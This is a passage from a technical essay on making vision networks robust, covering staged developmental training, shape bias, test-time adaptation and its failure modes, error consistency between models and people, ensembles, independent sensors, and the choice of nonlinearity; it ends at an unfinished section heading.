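Training on the stages in shuffled order reduced the error by 3.5 points compared with training on full colour, and using their natural order reduced it by another 2.5. Order mattered, but more than half of the benefit came from variety, which ordinary data augmentation also provides. The reversed schedule is a less informative comparison because it ends with nearly grey pictures, while the test pictures are in colour.

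Combining colour, blur and a rule that the network should represent nearby video frames similarly did much better, with an error of 72.0. Cai and colleagues then used this combination for the first 30% of training and ordinary augmentation for the rest, but kept the rule about frames throughout. Their training data were frames from a camera worn by one child. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, the staged version beat the shuffled one in all four combinations of architecture and learning method, by 7 to 23 points of corruption error. It beat standard training in three of the four, but with a vision transformer in the fourth, its error was 70.3, compared with 70.2 for standard training.

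Most earlier work on staged training focused on blur, but Lu and colleagues found that contrast mattered more. A network trained with only the contrast stages had a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone and 0.85 for the full diet. Contrast also improved robustness the most, while blur and colour helped mainly with blurred and JPEG-compressed pictures. They trained only one network per condition, but the gap between 0.73 and 0.41 is probably too large to be due to chance.

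The two conditions overlap more than their names suggest. In ordinary photographs the fine waves have little power, so a threshold on power also removes most of the fine detail. Unlike blur, it keeps strong detail, such as a sharp outline against the sky. Losing weak detail may help a network more than losing all detail equally.

### Is this learning, or a prior?

Every weight in these networks is learned. The network on the diet is trained on the same photographs as the ordinary one, but with information removed, so its extra robustness can't come from extra data. In ap Verlag's *Kleine KI-Modelle sehen robuster*, project leader Tim Kietzmann says that robust AI depends on how a model learns, not only on more data, larger models and more computing power.

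But the schedule depends on a human choice about which information to remove and when. That choice reflects an assumption that coarse, high-contrast structure is a better guide to what an object is than faint texture. The assumption is a prior introduced through the data, as it was when Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet. It is a soft prior because the network can still learn to use texture once the texture appears. The accuracy variant seems to do so, since it follows texture in about 30% of cue-conflict decisions.

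It is less clear that the prior has to come from human biology. The human measurements determine the shape of the curves, but the researchers chose the pace and the starting threshold by trial and error. They compared the human timetable with a shuffled one, which is a fairly weak baseline. A stronger test would compare it with another gradual timetable that has the same start and finish but isn't based on human development. It would also help to know how the diet compares with a strong augmentation method such as PRIME, and whether combining the two improves robustness further.

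### Does shape bias make a network robust?

Lu and colleagues regard robustness as a natural consequence of relying on shape. In their results, shape bias and robustness rose together. The shape variant was usually the most robust of the three and the accuracy variant the least. However, the diet changes many things about a network at once, so it could increase both without one causing the other.

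Raising shape bias by another method can test whether it causes robustness. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) first trained networks on edge maps, which are outline drawings made by software. This raised shape bias but did not consistently improve robustness to common corruptions. Training on pictures in altered styles improved both. If shape bias were the cause, training on edge maps should have improved robustness too.

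*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compared networks trained with different kinds of augmentation. Those with more shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise. The paper advises against trying to make networks robust by raising their shape bias. The developmental diet, however, raised both shape bias and robustness to noise, which suggests that how a network acquires its shape bias matters more than how much it has. The front-end experiments are consistent with this, since the version of EVNet with the highest shape bias was the least accurate on corrupted images.

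A high shape-bias score may not mean that a network is good at recognising shapes. In one comparison by Cai and colleagues, staged training raised a ResNet's shape bias from 41.1% to 45.1% but lowered its accuracy on plain black silhouettes from 54.4% to 41.1%. The silhouette test had only three categories, so it is a rough measure. Lu and colleagues used a harder test, in which the arrangement of things in a scene forms the shape of an object such as a bicycle or a panda. The shape variant identified the hidden shape in 36.2% of pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network trained on repainted pictures identified only 14.3%, although such training produces a high shape bias.

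Networks in general still have trouble with outlines. Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) reports that people did better than all of the more than 200 networks tested, which had many different designs, when only the silhouette identified an object. When the researchers filled animal outlines with small crosses, most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail".

Shape bias therefore seems to be a sign of some kinds of useful training, not itself a cause of robustness. Anyone who wants a network to cope with noise should test that directly rather than infer it from shape bias.

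### How senses adjust to their surroundings

After staged training ends, the network's weights normally stay fixed, so it processes its millionth foggy picture exactly as it did the first. Animal senses keep adapting to their surroundings. When you walk from sunlight into a dark cinema, you can barely see the seats, but over several minutes the receptors in your eyes become more sensitive and the room becomes visible.

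Neurons need this adjustment because their range is limited. Daylight can be more than a hundred million times brighter than starlight, but most neurons can't fire more than a few hundred pulses per second. A neuron with one fixed scale for all light levels would hardly distinguish anything at either end. Sensory adaptation shifts the scale to the level of recent inputs, so that small differences around that level produce clearly different responses.

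Neurons also adapt to contrast and movement, which can distort perception. After you stare at a waterfall for a minute, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards, because the neurons that respond to downward movement have reduced their response and the balance between "up" and "down" is temporarily wrong. The light adaptation in EVNet doesn't have this side effect, because it calculates its correction from the current picture alone. For the same reason, it can't learn anything about the conditions in which it is working.

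### Three ways to adapt a network in use

Test-time adaptation gives a trained network something like this ability. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, contrast it with older methods that prepare a network for new conditions and then freeze it. A frozen network cannot recover if conditions go beyond what its designers anticipated, whereas an adaptive one can use the new, unlabelled inputs to adjust.

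The simplest method changes no learned weights. Many networks, including ResNet-50, contain normalisation layers, which rescale each feature *z*:

$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. In normal use, μ and σ are stored averages from training. The adaptive version recalculates them from each incoming batch of pictures.

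Suppose a feature had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and one picture scores 6. Its normalised value is (6 − 4)/2 = 1. Now fog halves every value of the feature and adds 1, so the picture scores 4. With the stored figures, its normalised value is 0 and the evidence has vanished. But the fog has also changed the mean to 3 and the standard deviation to 1, and with these new figures the value is (4 − 3)/1 = 1 again. The same holds for any change that turns *z* into *az* + *b* with a positive *a*:

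$$\frac{(az+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Real fog affects distant objects more than near ones, so the correction is only approximate.

Tent, a method from 2021, adds a small amount of learning. It recalculates the means and standard deviations and then adjusts γ and β so that the network becomes more certain of its answers. Its measure of uncertainty is entropy, averaged over a batch of *B* pictures and *C* categories:

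$$L=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c=1}^{C}p(c\mid x_i)\,\log p(c\mid x_i)$$

With two categories, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. After each batch, Tent takes one step to lower *L*. The method relies on confident answers being right more often than less confident ones. If the network already leans towards the right answer for most pictures, making it more certain strengthens features that work in the new conditions.

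The third method, self-supervised test-time training, gives the network a practice task with known answers. In the version that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2020, the network learns two things during training, to name the object and to tell whether someone has rotated the picture by a quarter, half or three-quarter turn. The two tasks share their early layers. When a new picture *x* arrives, the software rotates it, so it knows the right answers to the second task, and adjusts the shared weights θ to lower the error on that task:

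$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{rotation}}(x)$$

where η sets the size of the step. Only then does the network name the object. This can work with a single picture, but the designer has to include the second task from the start, whereas the other two methods work on existing networks with suitable normalisation layers. It also requires a practice task that has something to do with the real one. Satellite photographs have no natural "up", for example, so rotation would teach a network little about them.

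### How much does adaptation help?

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared such methods on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to tiny pictures. Their network was trained only on clean pictures. They tested it on batches of 200 pictures with the same corruption at the same severity, and reset it before each new condition. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

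| Severity | No adaptation | New statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| 5 (strongest) | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |

At the highest severity, Tent adds 25 points with little computation, and 23 of them come from the new statistics alone. Tent helps most with noise, where it adds 28 points, and least with weather, where it adds 5, mainly because the network already performed fairly well on weather.

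Adaptation lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, depending on the method. Nearly all were mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the unadapted network was already right at least 90% of the time. This is probably because 200 pictures give a rougher estimate of a mean than the whole training set does, and when there is hardly any shift to correct, the error in that estimate outweighs the benefit of adapting.

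### How adaptation goes wrong

An adaptive network can adjust to changing conditions, which a fixed one cannot, but it may also adjust to changes it should ignore. The last experiment used large batches of images from mixed categories, all corrupted in the same way. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) calls this the "mild" scenario. The "wild" scenario includes images that arrive one at a time, streams in which some categories are much more common than others, and mixtures of several corruptions.

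Suppose a feature has the value 10 for pandas and 0 for everything else, and a tenth of the training pictures show pandas. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation 3, so a panda gets a normalised value of (10 − 1)/3 = 3. If a camera in a panda enclosure then sends a batch with nothing but pandas, the new mean is 10 and every picture gets a value of 0. The network has removed the panda signal as if it were an effect of fog. A batch of one picture has a similar problem, because its mean depends as much on the object as on the weather. Some networks avoid this by normalising each picture separately, in training as well as in use, but they have no stored averages to update and need a method such as Tent to adapt.

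Tent can also fail on long streams. It treats its own confident answers as correct, so a mistake can strengthen the features that led to it. Maharana and colleagues call this error accumulation. In the worst case, the network collapses and gives the same answer for every picture with complete certainty. This makes the entropy zero, the lowest possible value of Tent's objective. The network can also forget what it learned from labelled data, and it can't return to those data because test-time adaptation usually excludes them.

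Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no sign of collapse when they ran their methods through 256 consecutive batches, switching between six severe corruptions without a reset. But with 200 pictures per batch, that is less than half an hour of video at 30 pictures a second, and a car or a security camera has to run for far longer.

Newer methods restrict the learning. CoTTA averages predictions over altered copies of each picture and repeatedly resets some randomly chosen weights to their original values. SAR ignores unreliable pictures and restores the network when it detects a collapse. EATA filters out pictures with uncertain predictions and penalises changes to weights that mattered for the original task.

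Such caution can prevent most of the adaptation. In tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha, their simplified version of EATA differed on average by only 0.09 points from plain re-estimated statistics and by 1.08 from Tent. Its filters evidently removed so many pictures that the network hardly learned from the rest. That made it safer than Tent in principle, but on this benchmark it lacked Tent's small additional gain and still did harm in about as many conditions.

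Adaptation also gives attackers a new way to cause errors. A fixed network classifies each picture separately, so a manipulated picture can only change its own label. But when a network takes its statistics from the whole batch, one person's pictures can change the labels of everyone else's. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across 190 ordinary pictures, and an attacker adds ten pictures with a value of 20. The mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. An unaltered picture with a value of 2, which was strong evidence, now gets a value of only (2 − 1)/4.5 ≈ 0.2. With Tent, the damage can outlast the batch because the manipulated pictures also affect the weights. The risk is low for a camera whose owner controls all its input, and higher for an online service that puts strangers' pictures into the same batch.

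Speed also matters because a correct answer may be useless if it comes too late. *Tempora* (2026) therefore evaluates nine adaptation methods under time limits. On its hardware, an unadapted ResNet-50 takes about 39 milliseconds to process 64 images. Six of the nine methods also calculate gradients, which adds time to every batch. If images arrive as fast as the unadapted network can label them, these six methods must skip some or fall behind.

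All these methods fail on some changes. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a road surface whose appearance means "safe" when dry but "unsafe" when wet. If the images look the same and only their correct labels have changed, the unlabelled inputs contain no evidence of the change. The network then needs new labels or another sensor that can tell whether the road is wet.

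## Do different learning systems make different mistakes, and does combining them help?

A moisture sensor can help a car's camera because it can detect a wet road when the camera misses it. A second camera of the same make would help much less because it would make the same mistake. Likewise, combining trained networks helps more when they make different mistakes. Two networks that each label three quarters of pictures correctly may fail on the same pictures or on largely different ones, and we can't tell which from their accuracies alone.

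### How to measure shared mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed error consistency in 2020, in *Beyond Accuracy*, to measure how often two systems are both right or both wrong beyond what chance predicts. If the systems have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent, chance agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency, written κ, is the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement:

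$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The measure is 1 if both systems fail on exactly the same inputs and 0 if their failures overlap as much as chance predicts. A negative value means that one system tends to succeed where the other fails. The measure depends only on whether each answer is right, so two networks still count as agreeing if one mistakes a panda for a gibbon and the other mistakes it for a bottle.

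Two networks with accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5% would agree by chance on 0.765 × 0.755 + 0.235 × 0.245, or about 63.5%, of pictures. If they agree on 77%, κ is (0.770 − 0.635)/(1 − 0.635) ≈ 0.37.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret this number by imagining two equally accurate systems. The second copies the first's success or failure on a random share of inputs and is independent on the rest. κ then equals the share copied, so a κ of 0.37 is what copying on 37% of inputs would produce.

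The measure, κ, has two weaknesses. First, a difference in accuracy between two systems limits how high κ can be. If one system is right 95% of the time and the other 75%, they must disagree on at least 20% of inputs, so their κ can't exceed 0.27. Second, κ is noisy. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 pictures, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in a well-known benchmark. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures per system.

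### Do networks fail where people fail?

In 2020, *Beyond Accuracy* compared people with sixteen convolutional networks on cue-conflict images, outline drawings and silhouettes, and found that different networks mostly made the same mistakes. The networks agreed with one another more than people did. Agreement beyond chance (κ) was highest, at 0.79 on outline drawings, between two networks with different designs and very different depths, 18 and 121 layers. On cue-conflict images, κ was 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50.

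The same comparison included CORnet-S, which has feedback connections and was modelled on the primate visual system. Its κ was 0.07 with people and 0.71 with ResNet-50, so copying some of the brain's organisation hardly changed which pictures the network got wrong.

The very high agreement between networks may partly reflect how researchers read out the networks' answers. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* applied the measure to category decisions decoded from networks and from monkey brains, and found an average κ of 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between monkeys and 0.13 between networks and monkeys. The paper attributes the much higher earlier values between networks to biases in the decoders, the last step that turns features into labels. If so, the networks' features differ more than their answers suggest. But a decoder bias that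 the networks share would still weaken an ensemble that combines only their answers.

Klein and colleagues calculated the missing confidence intervals for a later benchmark, which covered 52 networks and 17 kinds of altered picture. The gap between people and networks remained, and the overall ranking of the networks was fairly stable. But many differences between individual networks were too small to be reliable, and every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely networks resemble the brain, any network ranked second to tenth could have been second.

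In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six image distortions that are rare even in huge web collections, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures. They tested 19 people and 58 vision models on the distorted images. People had usually been more accurate in earlier comparisons of this kind, but here the best models matched or beat the best people.

Similar accuracy still doesn't mean similar mistakes. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 80 of the silhouettes from the older experiments. Thirty-four were more accurate than the ten people who had sorted the same pictures, but only four of these reached the average κ between two people, 0.49, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ. The other thirty had a median κ of about 0.38, or 78% of the human figure.

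People's lower accuracy here needs some caution, because they saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second. The short exposure may help explain why they did worse here but beat every network in the silhouette tests that Deutschlandfunk reported. The lead of the top four models is also uncertain, because eighty pictures are few by Klein and colleagues' standard and κ between individual people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. It is safer to conclude that a model can now beat people without failing on the same pictures, and that a few models both beat people and tend to fail where they do.

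*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports that robust classifiers matched people's choices only about half the time on pictures designed to make the classifiers disagree with each other. Agreement with people was still between 45% and 55% on pictures that every participant put in the same category, so ambiguous pictures were not the reason.

Low consistency with people is a defect in a model of human vision, but it is useful when a machine checks a person's work or a person checks a machine's, provided that both are accurate.

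### What combining can gain

For numerical estimates, there is an exact formula for the benefit of disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995) used it in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. If *M* systems give estimates *f*ᵢ of a true value *y*, and *f̄* is their average, then

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}(f_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

When several systems' estimates are averaged, the squared error of the result equals the systems' average squared error minus their disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of their estimates from the mean. Suppose a pedestrian is 10 metres away and three systems estimate 8, 11 and 14 metres. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their squared distances from the mean of 11 are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. The combined estimate of 11 metres therefore has a squared error of 7 − 6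 = 1.

The disagreement term can't be negative, so the error of the combined estimate is never larger than the members' average error. It can be larger than the best member's error, though in this example the two are equal. Disagreement isn't worth pursuing for its own sake, because the members' average error can rise by just as much. If the estimates had been 5, 11 and 17, the average disagreement would have risen from 6 to 24, but the average error would have risen from 7 to 25, and the combined error would still be 1.

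Labels need a vote instead of an average. Suppose three systems each err on 20% of inputs and choose between two labels. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8)+(0.2)^3 = 0.104$$

so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. If the systems are identical, it stays at 20%. If they behave identically on a random half of the cases and independently on the rest, it is halfway between, at 15.2%. Each pair then has a κ of 0.5. Adding more voters of the same kind can't bring the error below 10%, because on the shared half they all still fail together 20% of the time.

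A vote can even increase errors. If exactly two of the three systems are wrong whenever any is, the majority errs on 30% of inputs. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the guarantee for averages doesn't apply to votes.

### Which differences produce different mistakes?

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 models to see which differences in training lead to different errors. They paired a fixed reference model, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with other models. Some differed from it only in their random starting weights, and others in hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), architecture, training objective or training data. For the main comparison they kept only partners with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that a partner's higher accuracy couldn't explain a better result.

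The table shows one or two partners of each kind. "One right" is the share of ImageNet test pictures that only one of the two networks labels correctly. The values of κ follow from the accuracies and this share. All other figures are percentages.

| Partner of ResNet-50 | Main difference | Alone | One right | κ | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Starting weights | 76.2 | 8.5 | 0.76 | 77.3 |
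| ResNet-50, 50% dropout | Hyperparameter | 75.0 | 9.7 | 0.74 | 77.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 76.9 | 11.4 | 0.68 | 78.7 |
| Vision transformer | Architecture | 74.6 | 14.7 | 0.60 | 78.9 |
| SimCLR | Objective | 75.6 | 12.8 | 0.65 | 78.4 |
| CLIP, small | Objective and data | 75.7 | 16.9 | 0.54 | 80.4 |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective and data | 75.5 | 23.0 | 0.37 | 83.4 |

Dropout switches off random units during training. SimCLR learns to match altered copies of the same picture, while CLIP and ALIGN learn from captioned pictures on the web.

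On average, networks made increasingly different errors as the difference between them went from starting weights to hyperparameters, architecture, objective and then training data. The best pair combined networks with accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5% and reached 83.4%, a gain of almost seven points, while pairing two ResNet-50s gained less than one point.

The order holds on average, but not for every network. The vision transformer in the table has the same objective as ResNet-50 but differs from it more than SimCLR does. Another transformer, trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset, differed only about as much as SimCLR. The categories also overlap, since a network with new data often has a new architecture and new settings. The partners that differed most had both a new objective and new data, so we can't tell from this comparison which matters more. Data is a plausible main cause, since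 CLIP's robustness to natural shifts came mainly from its training images, but what makes a network robust may not be what makes its mistakes different.

### Who wins when two networks disagree?

Combining networks that make different mistakes helps only if the combination tends to choose the right answer when just one network has it. In the ALIGN pair, both networks were right on about 64.5% of pictures, and exactly one was right on another 23%. Choosing a network at random for each of that 23% would give 64.5 + 11.5 = 76%, the same as the two networks' average. The pair reached 83.4%, so it must have chosen the right answer on roughly four out of five of those pictures. For two ResNet-50s with different starting weights, the figure was about three out of five.

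Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues first calibrated each network, which means rescaling its confidence so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. They then averaged the networks' scores, so more confident networks had more influence on the combined answer. Networks with very different training tended to be confident on different pictures. CLIP was stronger on human-made objects and ResNet-50 on plants and animals. Giving each network extra weight on its speciality added fewer than 15 correct answers, so the confidence scores evidently contained most of that information already.

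The features inside the networks also complemented each other. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues joined the features of two networks, kept the least redundant ones, and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier reached 76% accuracy with 2,304 features from two ResNet-50s, but needed only 512 when the features came from a ResNet-50 and CLIP.

Combining a network with a less accurate one can improve accuracy if their training was different enough. One ensemble started with a network that was 82.9% accurate and reached 86.7% by adding only networks below 78%, each chosen to raise the combined accuracy as much as possible. But adding a weaker network can also lower accuracy. The study's most accurate network scored 90.2% alone and 89.0% when combined with ResNet-50. The two networks had equal weight, so giving the stronger one more weight might have avoided the loss.

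### Building in different assumptions

The ALIGN pair gained from differences that nobody had designed for that purpose. Other researchers have deliberately given each member of a combination a different prior.

In *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions in CNNs*, Baidya and colleagues (2021) built versions of VOneNet, the network with a fixed model of the visual cortex, with different filters or cells. Different versions did well on different corruptions, much as removing VOneNet's fine-stripe filters had helped with noise and blur. An ensemble of several versions outperformed the base model in every category of corruption, with an average relative improvement of 38%. Training a single network to imitate the ensemble's outputs achieved part of this gain.

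This suggests that the uneven results of biological front-ends can become an advantage. But the 38% figure comes from comparing several networks with one, and averaging several ordinary networks would also have helped. The relevant comparison is with an ensemble of the same size whose members all have the same front-end.

In *Multi-Symmetry Ensembles*, Loh, Han and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained with opposite assumptions about rotation. They trained some ResNet-50s to represent a picture the same way after a quarter turn, and others to keep track of the turn. Ignoring rotation suits flowers, which look much the same from any angle, but orientation helps in recognising dogs. The networks that tracked rotation were slightly more accurate overall (76.9% against 76.0%), but those that ignored it did better in 36% of ImageNet's categories.

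A mixed ensemble therefore hedges against a wrong prior. The benefit was real but tiny, with five networks of both kinds reaching 79.43% accuracy and five that all tracked rotation reaching 79.17%. Pairing networks with opposite assumptions had raised the share of pictures that only one of the two got right from 15.6% to just 17.5%. On a large collection of plant and animal photographs, mixing three networks raised accuracy by 1.6 points.

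Mixing helped little or not at all on ImageNet-R, the test with paintings, cartoons and toys. Networks that tracked rotation were better in more than three quarters of its categories, so the opposite assumption could add little. Mixing helps when each assumption is right for a fair share of the inputs, but a designer may not know in advance whether that is true of a new kind of input.

### Can training force networks to disagree?

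Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, penalised similarity between networks directly, without changing the networks' built-in assumptions. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, then trained another with an extra term in its loss. They used a linear formula to reconstruct the new network's features at a chosen layer from the old network's, and the extra term raised the loss whenever the reconstruction succeeded.

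The penalty made the networks' middle layers almost completely dissimilar but changed their mistakes much less, with κ between two networks falling only from 0.52 to between 0.44 and 0.46. Combined accuracy rose from 95.4% to at most 95.7% for two networks, and from 95.9% to at most 96.1% for five. Two networks can evidently reach the same wrong answer using quite different features. Differences in two systems' wiring or features are therefore weak evidence that they will fail on different inputs. The same caution applies to variety among the units of a single network.

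Wald and colleagues note that earlier attempts to make the outputs themselves disagree had often lowered accuracy. This is because accurate networks agree mostly on correct answers, so penalising their agreement pushes one of them towards a mistake. For example, if two networks are each right 95% of the time, both must be right on at least 90% of inputs.

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested how encouraging or discouraging disagreement between networks affected nearly 600 ensembles. Encouraging disagreement could help ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, for which discouraging it was often harmless. For accurate networks, it therefore seems better to vary the training data or objective and see what diversity results than to encourage disagreement directly.

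### One larger network instead

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times the computation of one, so the fair test is whether it beats a single network that uses similar resources. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared standard ensembles, whose members differ mainly in their random start, with larger single networks. On shifted pictures, both did about as well as their accuracy on ordinary pictures predicted, so in the terms used for CLIP, the ensembles had no effective robustness. Ensembling improved accuracy on both ordinary and shifted pictures, but using a larger network could do so too.

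This weakens the case for ensembles as a remedy for distribution shift. It fits the small gain from adding a second ResNet-50, which makes mistakes similar to the first's (κ = 0.76). The conclusion is less certain for pairs such as ResNet-50 and ALIGN, because ALIGN has effective robustness of its own. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured their gains on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the seven-point gain is not evidence about performance on fog or cartoons.

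### Are newer models making the same mistakes?

Diversity from different data and methods may shrink if developers start using the same ones. The clearest measurements concern language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a version of κ that also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and the probability it assigns to each option. More capable models made more similar errors, even after correcting for accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and the paper's preliminary tests suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough to restore diversity.

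*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because some wrong answers are nearly right and two good models would both choose them. But combining two products from one company will probably help less than you would predict from their separate accuracies.

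Vision models may be converging in the same way, but this is less certain. Convergence is plausible because many now train on similar web pictures and attach similar language models. But the models that Athreya and Malladi tested still differed widely in how they grouped colours and objects, even within one company's range. An engineer can settle the question for any particular pair of models by measuring κ on the inputs that matter.

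### Separate programmers and separate sensors

Software engineers faced the same problem long before neural networks were common. Some hoped to make critical programs reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

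Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. Eight versions failed on each of two inputs. Some parts of the task were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on them even though they had not copied from one another.

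Most failures in the experiment affected only one version, so voting could still be useful. But the experiment shows that versions developed separately don't necessarily fail independently, and that multiplying their failure rates can make a system look far safer than it is. Networks share more than the students did, since they often learn from the same pictures with the same labels, and a picture that is hard for one is likely to be hard for another.

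Sensors that work on different physical principles are more likely to make independent errors, because they measure different signals. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues make the same comparison, noting that combining sensors relies on their errors being independent. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which could take over driving in German motorway traffic jams from 2022, used cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It also had a moisture sensor in a wheel arch, which can detect a wet road that looks dry in the camera image.

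The public argument that different sensors fail independently rests mostly on physics. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, argue that metal objects can confuse radar but not a camera, while bad weather harms a camera much more than radar. They require only approximate independence, meaning that joint failures are at most some fixed factor more common than complete independence would predict.

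That factor can change how often both channels fail together a hundredfold. Suppose each of two channels misses a hazard once in 10,000 hours of driving. If the misses are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If just 1% of one channel's misses also affect the other, both will fail about once in a million hours. That percentage can't be derived from physics, and measuring it takes millions of hours of driving or a convincing substitute. Mercedes-Benz and Mobileye do not appear to have published such a measurement. Fog is an obvious place to look for shared failures because it scatters laser light and blurs the camera's view.

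## Does mixing nonlinearities within one network help?

Giving the units of a single network different nonlinearities adds variety with less extra computation or hardware than a second network or sensor would need. Most networks use the same nonlinearity throughout a layer, often ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero. A mixed network might be more accurate, cope better with noise, or make errors that are more independent. Each of these benefits needs its own evidence.

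### What a nonlinearity makes easy to learn

Suppose a network has to decide whether a whole number from 0 to 9 is even or odd. Its output should be positive for even numbers and negative for odd ones, so it has to change sign nine times. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds a single bend to the output. Nine sign changes require at least nine straight pieces, and therefore at least eight ReLU units. After the last bend the output is a straight line, so the network eventually gives the same answer for every large number. Smoothing ReLU's corner hardly changes this. A single sine unit solves the task, because cos(π*x*), a shifted sine, is 1 for every even number and −1 for every odd one.

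The advantage reverses if the task is to decide whether the number is above 4.5. One ReLU unit and a constant can do this, and they still give the right answer for 1,000. A sine unit can fit the ten training numbers with half a wave, sin(π(*x* − 4.5)/9), but the wave later falls below zero and gives the wrong answer from 14 to 22.

The nonlinearity is therefore a prior. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured it in small networks with random weights, before any training. They split each network's output into waves and averaged the frequencies *k*, weighted by the strength *f̃*(*k*) of each wave:

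$$C=\frac{\sum_k \tilde f(k)\,k}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

A low *C* means that the output changes slowly as the input changes. ReLU networks almost always had a low *C*, regardless of depth or weight size. Smooth variants of ReLU, such as GELU and Swish, behaved similarly. Networks with sine or tanh (an S-shaped curve) produced much more complex outputs as their depth and weights increased.

The preference persisted after training. In a harder version of the even-or-odd task, networks added several numbers and decided whether the sum fell in the first part of a repeating cycle. A ReLU network learned this for a cycle of 10. For cycles of 7 and 4, it fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other nonlinearities learned all three versions, but only if the researchers suitably scaled the inputs to the nonlinearity.

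A bias towards simple functions can also lead networks to learn shortcuts. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which both a handwritten digit and a band of colour indicated the answer. Networks with a strong bias towards simple functions relied on the colour. A moderate bias towards complex functions helped networks learn the digit, but a stronger one made them worse at it.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an outer training loop to learn a nonlinearity for each task. For image classification, the learned functions were hardly better than ReLU, and those that started from ReLU ended up much like GELU. For predicting numbers and for tabular data, the learned functions were clearly better than ReLU. On collages of a digit and a photograph, a ReLU network relied entirely on the digit. With a nonlinearity learned for the photographs,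 the network relied more on the photograph, but after enough training it again relied mainly on the digit.

*Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, to look for nonlinearities that work better on unfamiliar data. The paper reports finding some that do, without losing accuracy on familiar data, where standard nonlinearities are hard to beat. The search used small networks and synthetic data.

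These experiments mostly replace one nonlinearity with another, so they show that the choice matters but not that a mixture is better. A mixture could hedge against a wrong choice, as the ensemble with opposite assumptions about rotation did. But if ReLU is already close to the best choice for classifying pictures, a mixture may improve little on that task.

### Neurons with different memories

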